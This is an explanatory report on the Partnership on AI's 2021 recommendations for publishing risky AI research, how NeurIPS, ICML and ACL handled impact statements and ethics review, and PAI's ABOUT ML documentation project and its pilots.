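However, the size of a scientific contribution is a poor measure of its danger. The Partnership on AI conceded in a footnote that a small improvement could be enough to bring a harmful technology into wide use. It said the separate review should handle such cases, because asking authors to list familiar harms again would achieve little. That is reasonable as long as someone refers the paper to the separate review, but the authors' short statement gives reviewers little reason to do so.

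The rule also depends on there being a good discussion for authors to cite. If every team treats its own work as incremental, they may all cite one another or some general remark about misuse. Something similar happened at NeurIPS in 2021. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that authors commonly attributed the risks of their papers to the whole subfield. One team wrote that its work would bring no new negative impact "beyond what is already known". Under PAI's rule, this statement could be proper or evasive, and a reviewer would have to know the subfield well to tell which.

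A year after the white paper, Ashurst and colleagues, including Campbell, still called proportionality an open question. They suggested judging a paper on two scales, one from theory to application and the other from incremental to innovative. This would catch some of the cases that PAI's main rule misses, such as a modest improvement to a system that police forces are about to buy.

### Protecting candour

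The second idea is to judge how well authors reflect on risks separately from whether their paper should be published. If reviewers reject papers because the authors admit to serious risks, authors will stop admitting them. PAI wanted reviewers to credit a frank and thorough discussion, and a different group to decide what to do about the risk. That group should not rely only on what the author has disclosed.

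The separation reduces the penalty for candour but can't remove it, since a frank discussion may be what brings the paper to the second group's attention. Suppose this group would reject 30 per cent of papers with a certain risk if it knew about the risk, and would discover the risk half the time without the author's help. Hiding the risk would then cut the chance of rejection on that ground from 30 to 15 per cent. The author would benefit from hiding it unless the poorer discussion raised the chance of rejection in ordinary peer review by more than 15 percentage points. Authors thus have reason to be candid if peer reviewers penalise thin discussions, or if the experts are good at finding risks themselves. PAI asked for both, but finding risks takes skilled reviewers with time to investigate, and they are scarce.

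In 2021, NeurIPS kept ethics review only partly separate from ordinary review. Ethics reviewers wrote their own comments, but the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighed these together with the ordinary reviews and made one decision. Authors couldn't know how much a risk they disclosed had affected that decision.

### One paper from start to finish

An invented example shows how the recommendations would work together, and that people wouldn't use them in numerical order. A university team wants to recognise people in ordinary video by the way they walk, and hopes this will help doctors monitor patients with Parkinson's disease.

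At the first planning meeting, the head of the laboratory warns that a system that recognises patients could also identify protesters who have covered their faces. The team considers comparing each patient only with that patient's own earlier recordings, so the system would not need to tell strangers apart. But several patients share each hospital corridor, so the researchers keep the identification step and agree to return to the question.

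Halfway through, they present the work at a seminar and invite a civil liberties lawyer. She asks whether the method works across different cameras. A doctoral student tests this and finds that it does, which means someone could use it to follow a person from street to street. The head of the laboratory thanks the student publicly and makes the finding part of her thesis.

The team then reports in its paper that the method needs ten seconds of video, where earlier methods needed two minutes. The team cites existing work on the general dangers of surveillance and uses its own discussion to explain what has changed, which is that ten seconds is about as long as a pedestrian stays in view of a street camera. The paper also reports that training took two days on eight processors, so a small police department or a private investigator could afford to repeat it.

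The conference's reviewers rate the discussion as good but incomplete, because the authors overlooked that people whose disability gives them an unusual walk would be the easiest to track. They ask for a paragraph on this, and don't mark the paper down for being dangerous.

The team refers the work to the separate panel, which includes a neurologist and a specialist in surveillance law. The panel recommends that the team publish the method and results but give the trained model only to hospitals that apply for it. Restricting the model would slow down a determined police force but not stop it, because the paper describes the method and the training is cheap. A stricter panel might remove some technical details, but this would make the paper less useful to other medical researchers.

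If the team instead used an existing method and only raised its accuracy from 96 to 99 per cent, the advance would be incremental, and two sentences and a citation would satisfy the reviewers. But wrong identifications would fall from four in a hundred to one in a hundred, which might persuade a city to buy the system. The team's statement would not alert the conference to this danger, and the paper would reach the panel only if a reviewer happened to notice it.

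### PAI's objections to its own advice

PAI devoted a section of the white paper to what might go wrong with its recommendations. Some of its replies are stronger than others.

The most practical objection is that the recommendations add work for authors, who already struggle to meet conference deadlines, and for reviewers, who already have too much to read. PAI replied that researchers reporting minor advances could write very little, and that a database of experts would make reviewers easier to find. The burden on authors does seem small. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by PAI staff and others, cited a survey in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS 2020 statements. Reviewing is the larger problem. That conference received more than 9,000 submissions, so ten extra minutes from each of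 three reviewers per paper would have added at least 4,500 hours. A database helps organisers find reviewers but doesn't give those reviewers more time, and PAI acknowledged that some of the experts might need payment.

The two-hour figure is less reassuring about box-ticking. PAI feared that clumsy rules would produce empty statements and turn researchers against the effort. It recommended clear guidance, example statements, transparent decision-making and support from senior people. These measures would help authors who are willing but unsure what to write, but they would do less for those who think the task is pointless, who might just copy the examples. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that overly prescriptive guidance leads to boilerplate.

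Srikumar and colleagues suggested that conferences might make the exercise voluntary at first, so that authors would have no reason to game it. NeurIPS no longer required a statement in 2021, and Liu and colleagues found one in only 32.9 per cent of papers. The median length of those in the main text was 113 words, compared with 136 the year before. Removing the requirement thus reduced the number of statements without making them longer, although length is only a rough measure of the thought put into them.

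Statements may also create a false sense of security. Researchers and reviewers might believe they had covered every risk when they had missed the worst one. PAI replied that reflection should continue as the research develops and the field gets better at it. This is sound advice, but PAI didn't recommend any way to follow it after publication, such as returning to a paper two years later to compare its predictions with what happened. That comparison would show authors whether their forecasts were accurate.

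PAI also worried that companies would discuss minor risks to draw attention away from those in their main business. It proposed the separate review to address this, since the review would not depend on the authors' account. Outside experts can notice when a well-known risk is missing, but they are less likely to notice the omission of one that only the company's own tests have revealed.

Authors might also understate their contribution to avoid having to reflect on it. PAI gave no specific reply to this objection, but it is weaker than it looks, because conferences reward novelty and an author who played down a discovery would risk rejection. Ashurst and colleagues also observed that academic life encourages researchers to exaggerate the usefulness of their work. Authors would be more tempted to tell technical reviewers that the method is a major advance while saying in the same paper's impact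 statement that it adds no new risk. Reviewers could catch this by comparing the two passages.

A detailed discussion of misuse might show criminals how to do harm, so PAI suggested that authors could submit sensitive passages for review and remove them before publication. This is probably unnecessary for most papers. Liu and colleagues found that authors kept mentioning the same few misuses, including deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, which would teach criminals nothing new. If a paper does reveal a new form of attack, removing the passage also withholds the warning from people who could prepare defences. The conference would also have to check its reviews for the removed material, because NeurIPS made the reviews of accepted papers public in 2021.

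PAI took seriously the concern that its proposals might lead researchers to avoid basic work with no obvious benefit and reviewers to reject harmless papers. It repeated its earlier view that openness was usually right, and added that withholding parts of a paper should be rare. Most of the recommendations call for more disclosure. In the 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, reviewers asked for additions in 66.7 per cent and removals in 6.3 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, remained private, and any severe decisions would be among them. PAI also set no threshold for withholding, so each conference would have to decide for itself which cases qualified.

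The last objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm and how much it matters. PAI proposed more discussion at conferences and pointed to human rights law as common ground. It also noted that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree. Human rights law can help a panel identify who might suffer and how, but not determine how likely the harm is or how much benefit would justify the risk. Panels are most likely to disagree on those last two questions.

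Experience with other review bodies gives little support to PAI's optimism on this point. Prunkl and colleagues cited several studies in which institutional review boards reached very different decisions, even on the narrower question of risks to participants. They also described a 2015 dispute at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, over a paper that studied internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. The committee's members had no shared norm for settling the issue, and after a long debate they published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems.

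### Work left undone

PAI listed several tasks for later. One was to sort AI research into levels of risk, so that funders, authors and journals would know which projects need extra care. It offered a preliminary list of warning signs:

- The technique makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale.
- The research involves vulnerable communities or legally protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious field.
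- It departs radically from the usual designs of machine learning systems.
- It allows the impersonation of humans or human abilities.
- Its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

The list is broad, since almost any capable chatbot imitates a human ability and a harmless new design could show the fourth sign. PAI did not rank the signs or specify how many would make a project high-risk, so the list can help flag projects for closer review but isn't enough to determine their level of risk. It would still have helped with both versions of the walking study, because tracking people through a city threatens civil liberties even if the technical advance is small.

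PAI also asked the field to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board that handled the bird flu papers. The government created that board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and PAI hoped AI researchers wouldn't wait for a similar shock. PAI did not specify who would appoint the members or whether anyone would have to follow their advice. A national board would have no authority over laboratories abroad.

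The largest gap in the recommendations was deployment. PAI acknowledged that publishing and deploying AI overlap, but it addressed only publication. It observed that AI had no equivalent of aviation's established safety standards, methods of risk analysis and ways to hold companies accountable. PAI encouraged companies to develop common protocols with outsiders and to share what they learned, but it proposed no protocol of its own until its 2023 guidance on foundation models.

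## What conferences and laboratories did about publication after 2021

Two of PAI's six recommendations resemble the compulsory impact statement and separate ethics review that NeurIPS had already introduced in 2020. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) describes both NeurIPS measures. The conference soon dropped the statement but kept the review.

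### What authors wrote in 2020

The 2020 rules did not make clear to authors whether a candid impact statement could get their paper rejected. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) pointed out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference's answers to frequently asked questions ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

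Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30 per cent, ahead of bias and fairness (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Only 10 per cent mentioned the environment, and only 6 per cent mentioned jobs. Efficiency is mainly a technical merit, and authors didn't always explain whom it would help. Some statements listed only benefits.

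*AI Ethics Statements*, a larger study by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), covered all 1,898 accepted papers. Statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for applications papers. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledged, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

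A short statement can be adequate. Under PAI's later rule that reflection should match the size of the contribution, a modest theorem needs only a sentence or two. The longest statement came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a major advance. It ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The tilt towards benefits is harder to defend, since NeurIPS had asked for both good and bad outcomes. Ashurst and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives, because NeurIPS made the statement compulsory but set no standard of quality. They also found that over 16 per cent of the papers had an author from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, so one company's reluctance to discuss certain risks could affect a large part of the literature.

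### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS announced the replacement, a paper checklist, on 26 March 2021, about six weeks before PAI's white paper. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covers limitations, code, data and potential negative effects on society. Authors may answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and the organisers promised to tell reviewers to reward frankness about harms. PAI also argued for protecting such candour.

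NeurIPS did not count the 2020 impact statement towards the page limit, but from 2021 it counted any discussion of harm. It raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room. Beygelzimer and colleagues encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss societal effects, though authors could also use it for another experiment.

After NeurIPS made discussion of societal effects optional, most papers left it out, and not all the authors who included it took it seriously. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five put one into practice. Although NeurIPS now asked specifically about negative effects, 84 of the statements discussed positive ones.

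### The separate ethics review

In 2021 NeurIPS expanded its ethics review and recruited 105 specialists. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

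The main difficulty was finding the papers that needed ethics review. In an experiment on the consistency of peer review, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees each. The original committees flagged 23 papers and the duplicate committees flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags probably weren't random, but a committee could easily miss a risky paper. The organisers found some of the missed papers, including work on generating faces and voices, through a late keyword search. The specialist reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, with one reviewer seeing an ethical problem and the other seeing none.

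PAI's proposed panel would also depend on reviewers to send it the right papers, and better instructions may help them do so. In 2023 NeurIPS made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. The overall share of flagged submissions fell from 4.37 per cent in 2022 to 3.77 per cent in 2023, which the ethics review chairs took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously (NeurIPS, 2023). The main-track figures give less support to that reading. In 2022, 80 of the track's 362 flagged papers had no area of concern marked. Excluding those 80, the track's rate rose from 2.7 per cent in 2022 to 3.2 per cent in 2023. The fall was much clearer in the datasets and benchmarks track, from 25 to 11 per cent.

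The review also covers much more than PAI had in mind. In both 2021 and 2023, about a fifth of the flagged main-track papers had flags for inappropriate applications and impact, the category closest to downstream consequences. Other flags concerned issues such as privacy, legal compliance and plagiarism.

### What the conferences require now

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, 2023). One provision, which resembles PAI's draft toolkit, is that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. The code also suggests that authors describe the computing resources needed to train their model, one of the three things PAI wanted in every paper.

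The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track still requires the checklist but doesn't require a separate section on broader impacts. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers but can't reject them, though the programme chairs can do so "in extreme cases". The ethics reviewers therefore have less power than PAI proposed.

The review has also become less public. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged papers publicly and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. In 2021 those reviews were public, so Liu and colleagues could study them. The new rule protects authors from embarrassment but will make it harder for outsiders to check whether reviewers treat similar papers alike.

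ICML, another large machine learning conference, kept the impact statement. The author instructions from ICML (2026) refer to an impact statement policy in the call for papers. In its 2025 guidance on ethics flags, ICML told authors who use copyrighted data to address this in the statement.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, uses both a checklist and ethics review. For the 2022 meeting of its North American chapter (NAACL), authors had to complete a checklist on responsible research before a paper could appear, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, requires reviewers to justify every ethics flag, and ethics chairs screen the flagged papers before assigning a full review. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that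 too many flags could hold up valuable research.

Outright rejection has been rare at ACL as well. In 2021 its ethics committee conditionally accepted 28 papers and rejected none, according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021). But the committee decided only on papers that had passed technical review, and it would have rejected several of the papers that failed.

These conferences are not typical of the whole field. At the end of 2022, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that most conferences and journals had yet to start any ethics review. They were particularly concerned about computer vision, where research is often closer to uses such as policing.

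### Review inside laboratories

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is the best-documented example of the early review that PAI wanted from research leaders. It requires AI researchers who apply for certain funding to identify risks to society and explain how their project's design will reduce them. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) gives the same reason as PAI for starting early: conferences enforce their rules only at the end of a project, after researchers have settled on their data and models.

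Companies reveal less about how they review research. PAI observed in 2021 that some already reviewed research internally but rarely published the details. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford University had launched major ethics reviews. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) described the company's approach to responsible AI as "fully embedded" in its research and product development, but this description doesn't show how often a review changes a project or delays a paper.

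PAI's request that leaders praise researchers who point out dangers is even harder to assess, because there is little public evidence of whether leaders give such praise inside a company.

### Publishing less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage in which one researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the Google research behind today's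 language models.

DeepMind replied that it still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens Research Release Amid AI Competition*. This doesn't contradict the scientists, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would help a rival most.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) had foreseen this problem in its draft material on internal review, where it listed pressures that could distort decisions in either direction. Researchers' need to publish for their careers and the market power gained by giving software away favour openness, while excessive caution and the competitive value of secrets favour silence. PAI's six recommendations concern research that might harm society, so they offer little help when a company simply wants to keep a commercial secret.

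Safety and competition can recommend the same decision, since a paper that teaches a rival to build a powerful model may also teach a criminal. But they should lead to different patterns over many papers:

- A laboratory worried about misuse would withhold a dangerous method even if it had no commercial value, and publish a harmless one that rivals could use. A laboratory protecting its lead would do the opposite.
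- A delay for safety should last until a defence is ready. A delay for competitive reasons should last until the company has launched its product or its rivals have caught up.
- A laboratory concerned about safety would share withheld work early with outsiders who can build defences, and would be willing to publish flaws in its own products once it had fixed them.

The reports about DeepMind suggest competition more than fear of misuse. The embargo covered papers of strategic value and ran for a fixed period, apparently whether or not anyone had prepared a defence. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* described a stricter review for papers that might interest competitors, and a ban on revealing secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. DeepMind was also slow to publish information the public needed to judge the risks. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind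 of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August 2025 of breaking its safety pledges because its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. Fear of misuse does not explain that delay well, since a laboratory can leave dangerous details out of a safety report.

The evidence on the embargo is thin, because it comes from one newspaper's interviews and nobody outside DeepMind has a list of the affected papers. A log of each delayed paper, with the reason for the delay and the release date, would be much better evidence, and an independent auditor could check it without making the papers public. PAI's white paper made the milder suggestion that, ideally, research leaders would publicly discuss how their review worked and what they had learned.

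### How much was PAI's doing

Conference practice moved partly in PAI's direction. Authors at the main machine learning and language conferences now face questions about ethics, and specialists review some of the risky papers. But NeurIPS no longer requires authors to discuss consequences, and the secrecy reported at DeepMind conflicts with PAI's view that openness is usually right.

According to Srikumar and colleagues, a 2021 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* referred to PAI's white paper when announcing that the journal would ask for an ethical statement in research that identifies people or uses related sensitive data. Meta cited PAI's publication norms for its OPT-175B model. The reading list attached to the NeurIPS code of ethics includes PAI's later framework for synthetic media, but not the white paper.

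There is much less evidence that PAI caused the changes. NeurIPS introduced its impact statement, ethics review and checklist before the white paper appeared, and the paper discussed the statement and the checklist as existing experiments. The 2020 requirement followed a proposal by Hecht and colleagues to change peer review. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for setting up their own reviews.

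PAI may have had some influence before the white paper. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 drew on a workshop about broader impacts held at the 2020 conference, a survey of authors, and conversations with other researchers. PAI called this "our" workshop, and its organisers included Rosie Campbell, who led the white paper, and Deborah Raji, who later co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review. PAI's ideas could plausibly have reached NeurIPS this way, but the NeurIPS organisers did not say which ideas, if any, came from PAI.

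The journal's policy change is the best evidence of PAI's direct influence. The journal cited the white paper when it made the change, and someone from the journal had contributed to the text. But that contribution also makes PAI's influence less certain, because the journal may already have been planning the change at the time.

### The end of the workstream

In the white paper, PAI promised future versions that might also address groups such as funders and policymakers. PAI also advertised for a researcher to work on publication for six to twelve months, and filled the post, but this fellowship was part of preparing the white paper rather than a later version. The advertisement, Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, dates from 2020, since it describes the NeurIPS requirement as having been announced "earlier this year".

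PAI held a public panel on the subject in 2021 and brought conference organisers together to compare experiences. In December 2022, eighteen months after the white paper, PAI staff were still asking for basic evidence about what worked. The article they led that month, by Srikumar and colleagues, recommended more research on the effects of ethics review, more experiments with it and regular meetings where organisers could share results.

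That article is the workstream's last known product. In September 2026, PAI's project page still presented the 2021 white paper as the project's result and described the draft toolkit as work in progress. PAI seems to have let the project lapse without formally closing it. Four months after the article appeared, PAI held the workshop that began its work on guidance for deploying foundation models.

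## ABOUT ML and the documentation of machine learning systems

In April 2019, a few weeks after its dinner on publishing risky research, PAI launched ABOUT ML, short for "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles". The project concerned the records that developers keep about a machine learning system, such as where its data came from, what it is for and how well it performs. In its 2021 white paper, PAI recommended including a few such facts in research papers, but ABOUT ML was mainly for organisations that build and use working systems.

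Raji and Yang set out the plan in *ABOUT ML* in December 2019, when both worked at PAI. They noted that 47 of 50 published statements of AI principles mentioned transparency. But the industry had no standard way to put the principle into practice, so each team had to decide what to disclose and to whom.

### From scattered templates to a reference document

Researchers had already proposed several templates. Mitchell, Wu and others (2018) introduced the model card, a short document that states what a trained model is for and how it performed in tests, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. The same year, Timnit Gebru and others proposed the datasheet, a similar document for datasets that answers questions about why a dataset was created, how it was collected and what uses it suits.

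These and other templates ranged from one page to more than ten. Some covered only one kind of data, and nobody had established which worked best. PAI wanted to consolidate them and had suitable people for the task, since Gebru and Margaret Mitchell helped start the project and Raji had co-written the model cards paper. But the templates came mostly from researchers and very large companies. Raji and Yang pointed out that civil rights groups, governments, smaller firms and the people affected by these systems had contributed little or nothing.

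PAI therefore borrowed its procedure from the bodies that write internet standards. It published a first draft, "v0", which summarised the research, and invited public comments. A steering committee of 30 people from Partner organisations would consider the comments and approve each new version by "rough consensus", which does not require unanimity.

PAI also worked with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which had a method called Diverse Voices for consulting people technology policy usually overlooks. Its panels in late 2019 included lay users of expert systems, members of low-income communities, and people who decide which systems an organisation buys. The panellists wanted developers to talk to communities early and often about how they would use people's data. They also asked for a more readable text, and PAI added boxes with definitions and plain explanations. According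 to PAI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, the new version was an update "with enhanced focus on readability and utility" and not an overhaul. The panels seem to have changed the presentation more than the substance.

Raji and Yang had expected version 1 in early 2020, but PAI released it in mid-2021. *About This Document and Version Numbering*, part of the reference document, sets out three goals. Companies would first document systems for internal oversight, then adapt the records for outsiders, and finally spread the practice across the industry. PAI reasoned that a company needs staff, tools and habits for collecting the information before it can publish any of it.

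### What a team would record

The reference document covers each stage of a system's life cycle. For data, these are the reasons for creating a dataset and its collection, processing, contents, use, distribution and maintenance. For models, they are specification, training, evaluation, integration into a product and maintenance. An appendix compiles the questions from six earlier templates. Teams choose what suits them, because PAI wanted to avoid "a rigid list of requirements". The drawback is that two teams can follow the advice and still produce records that can't be compared.

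In a hypothetical example of how the stages fit together, a housing association receives repair requests through an online form and trains a small classifier to mark the urgent ones.

| Stage | What the team records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data specification | The purpose is to put urgent repairs first. The association paid for the work. | Whether anyone later uses the data for something else, such as rating tenants |
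| Collection | 10,000 requests from the online form, and none made by telephone | Who is missing, such as older tenants who prefer to phone |
| Processing and judgement calls | Two employees labelled each request. They disagreed on 900, which a supervisor decided. | How far "urgent" is a matter of opinion |
| Composition | 1,000 urgent requests, and 600 requests in languages other than English | Whether each kind of request has enough examples |
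| Distribution | The data stays inside the association. | Whether a contractor should have a copy |
| Model specification | The model orders the queue, and an employee still reads every request. | Whether managers have since let the model reject requests |
| Training | 8,000 requests, with the method and settings | Whether another engineer can reproduce the model |
| Evaluation | The model found 180 of the 200 urgent requests among the other 2,000. | Whether it works equally well for all tenants |
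| Integration | Employees can move any request up the queue. | Whether the software really lets them |
| Maintenance | A named engineer repeats the test every six months. | Whether a test is overdue |

The evaluation record is useful only if it reports more than the overall success rate of 90 per cent. Suppose the model found 171 of 185 urgent requests in English, but only 9 of 15 in other languages. The rates are then 92 and 60 per cent, so a tenant who reports a gas leak in Polish is more likely to wait. With only 15 messages, the true rate for other languages could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 80 per cent. The collection and composition records would help the team find out why it has so few examples and where to get more.

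The Partnership on AI's *Preliminary Synthesized Documentation Suggestions* recommends giving engineers more technical detail and the public a short, simple account. A tenant might need only two sentences about how the queue works and how to complain.

### Three pilots

PAI next tested its advice in three organisations. The first pilot, in 2022, was with Biologit, an Irish start-up whose product collects drug safety information from medical journals. Biologit had already used PAI's material to write extensive documentation. PAI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* reports that the team had followed the guidelines "meticulously" but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why and for whom. This result is awkward for a reference document, but PAI treated it as a reason to offer workshops. Bruno Ohana, Biologit's chief technology officer, said afterwards that the company's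 documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant".

The second pilot was with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid (UN OCHA). Aid organisations voluntarily send the centre models that predict crises and fill in a model card, and volunteer experts review the technical and ethical sides. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) reports that the aid organisations found the card tedious and worried about bad publicity. The reviewers could see only what the organisations submitted, and because their advice wasn't binding, they often never learned whether anyone had acted on it. When PAI asked whether the pilot had helped the centre achieve its goals, one participant replied "Not yet", but called it a good starting point. Others wanted more concrete changes to the review process.

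Intuit, a large American financial software company, took part in the pilot in 2023. Four employees attended five workshops about a model that reads identity fields in tax documents. Tanjaya (2024), in *ABOUT ML in Practice*, found that the team behind the model kept good records but scattered them across task tickets, chat messages, shared documents and code repositories. Other teams followed their own standards, and information about older models was hard to trace. By the end, the participants had outlined an ideal model card. Intuit had also wanted to use documentation for regulatory compliance, but PAI ruled this outside the pilot's scope.

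Participants in all three pilots often said that keeping documents up to date was a challenge. *Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) quotes a Biologit employee who said that the company often wrote documents "long after a release". Participants rated the time required as high and the financial cost as low. Tanjaya recognised that the low financial rating was misleading because employers pay for their employees' time.

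The pilots are good evidence of the obstacles but weak evidence that PAI's recommendations work. They involved a handful of people in each organisation, and PAI ran them and wrote the summaries. The surveys recorded what participants thought of documentation but did not measure whether their records became more accurate or helped anyone make a better decision. PAI had planned to call a practice "best practice" only when it had enough evidence, and these three pilots could not provide enough.

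### Why documentation fails

PAI's own research suggests that the people who write documentation often gain little from it. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners, half of them from companies that provide AI platforms. A start-up founder called documentation a "luxury". Engineers said it did not count towards promotion, and one participant who led documentation at a large company said practitioners saw little reason to spend time writing down what they already knew. All the interviewees already worked on documentation in some way, so other practitioners are probably less enthusiastic about it.

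Chang and Custis recommended training staff, getting support from senior managers and explaining the benefits of documentation. Documentation helps new employees learn a project and stops teams repeating mistakes, but these benefits mostly come later and go to people other than the engineer who fills in the model card. Explaining the benefits doesn't reward that engineer for the work, but changing the promotion criteria might.

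Companies also fear giving away trade secrets or showing attackers where a system is weak. In its reference document, PAI rejects intellectual property as a "blanket excuse" for leaving things out, and promises to identify what every company should be willing to share. For each kind of information, the document discusses the benefits and risks of disclosure. A dataset's stated purpose, for example, helps others avoid misusing it but may reveal business strategy. But PAI's plan for public documentation starts partly from what organisations are willing to share, so a reluctant company can still withhold information.

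Documentation may also have no clear audience. One UN OCHA participant described documents as either too technical for anyone but specialists or too general to be useful. PAI's main remedy was to have teams identify each audience and its needs before writing. This makes the documents more useful, but a team that writes a separate version for each audience has more documents to keep up to date.

The hardest problem is that readers usually can't tell whether a record is true. The housing association's engineers could keep adjusting their model until it did well on the 2,000 test requests, then report the result as if the model had never seen them, and the documentation would look the same. At UN OCHA, the centre's staff worried that organisations would leave unflattering facts off their model cards, and concluded that the staff member coordinating the review should "pry if needed". That can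 work when someone has the time and authority to ask. PAI also suggested that outside auditors use its list of questions, but an auditor needs access to the model or its test data to verify the answers, and ABOUT ML is voluntary, so a company can refuse.

Other documentation efforts have met these obstacles too. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) examined 37 proposed frameworks and 21 empirical studies of their use. It found too few incentives and resources, poor cooperation within organisations, and documentation that fitted badly into daily work.

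### Comparing eight policy frameworks

Tanjaya reports that the White House cited the ABOUT ML reference document in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as an example of moving from principles to practice. A common documentation standard has taken longer to develop. PAI had promised a "playbook" of templates, but its *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource* page still describes templates as planned. In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST was still outlining a possible standard for documenting datasets and models. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) leaves out whole AI systems because researchers have studied their documentation less thoroughly.

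By 2024 governments were writing their own documentation requirements, and PAI moved its work towards foundation models. In October that year it published "Policy Alignment on AI Transparency", which compared eight policy frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, a US executive order, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul. Most were voluntary, but the AI Act was binding and the executive order was partly binding.

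The Partnership on AI found that documentation was a common feature of the frameworks. They most often mentioned technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports, but most gave little detail about what these should contain. PAI's own deployment guidance, which it used for comparison, was more specific about some documents, such as a "key ingredient list" for each model.

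The frameworks also differed in which models they covered. The AI Act placed extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while the general threshold in the US executive order was ten times higher, at 10^26. PAI urged governments to agree on thresholds and prioritize standard documents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the remaining frameworks still differed.

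PAI's recommendation is sensible because a developer could then prepare one document for several authorities. A shared template would also make omissions easier to spot, since every developer would have to fill in the same headings, but it would not ensure that the figures under those headings are true.

### Recording what happens after release

A model card written at launch can't describe what people later do with the model. PAI turned to this in its first progress report, "Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models", by Albert Tanjaya and Jacob Pratt, which drew on more than 30 contributors from companies, universities and civil society. The Partnership on AI identified four practices:

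- sharing information about usage, such as the countries, industries and tasks in which people use a model
- enabling and sharing research on effects on society, including jobs and the environment
- reporting safety incidents and violations of the provider's policies, along with the response
- sharing what users report and how the provider acts on it.

The report gives more than 70 examples of organisations collecting or publishing such information, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that the task is impossible. But PAI found that the field lacked agreed norms, and that companies had weak incentives to share data and few good systems for doing so. A provider that publishes a frank list of incidents may look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes nothing.

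PAI therefore recommended that policymakers explore where rules are needed and plan national monitoring of deployed models. This goes further than the original ABOUT ML project, which relied mainly on persuading companies that documentation was in their interest.

Rules of this kind would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can count requests and investigate complaints. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run it without telling anyone. PAI had no ready method for documenting the effects of these open models and recommended research into how to collect the information.

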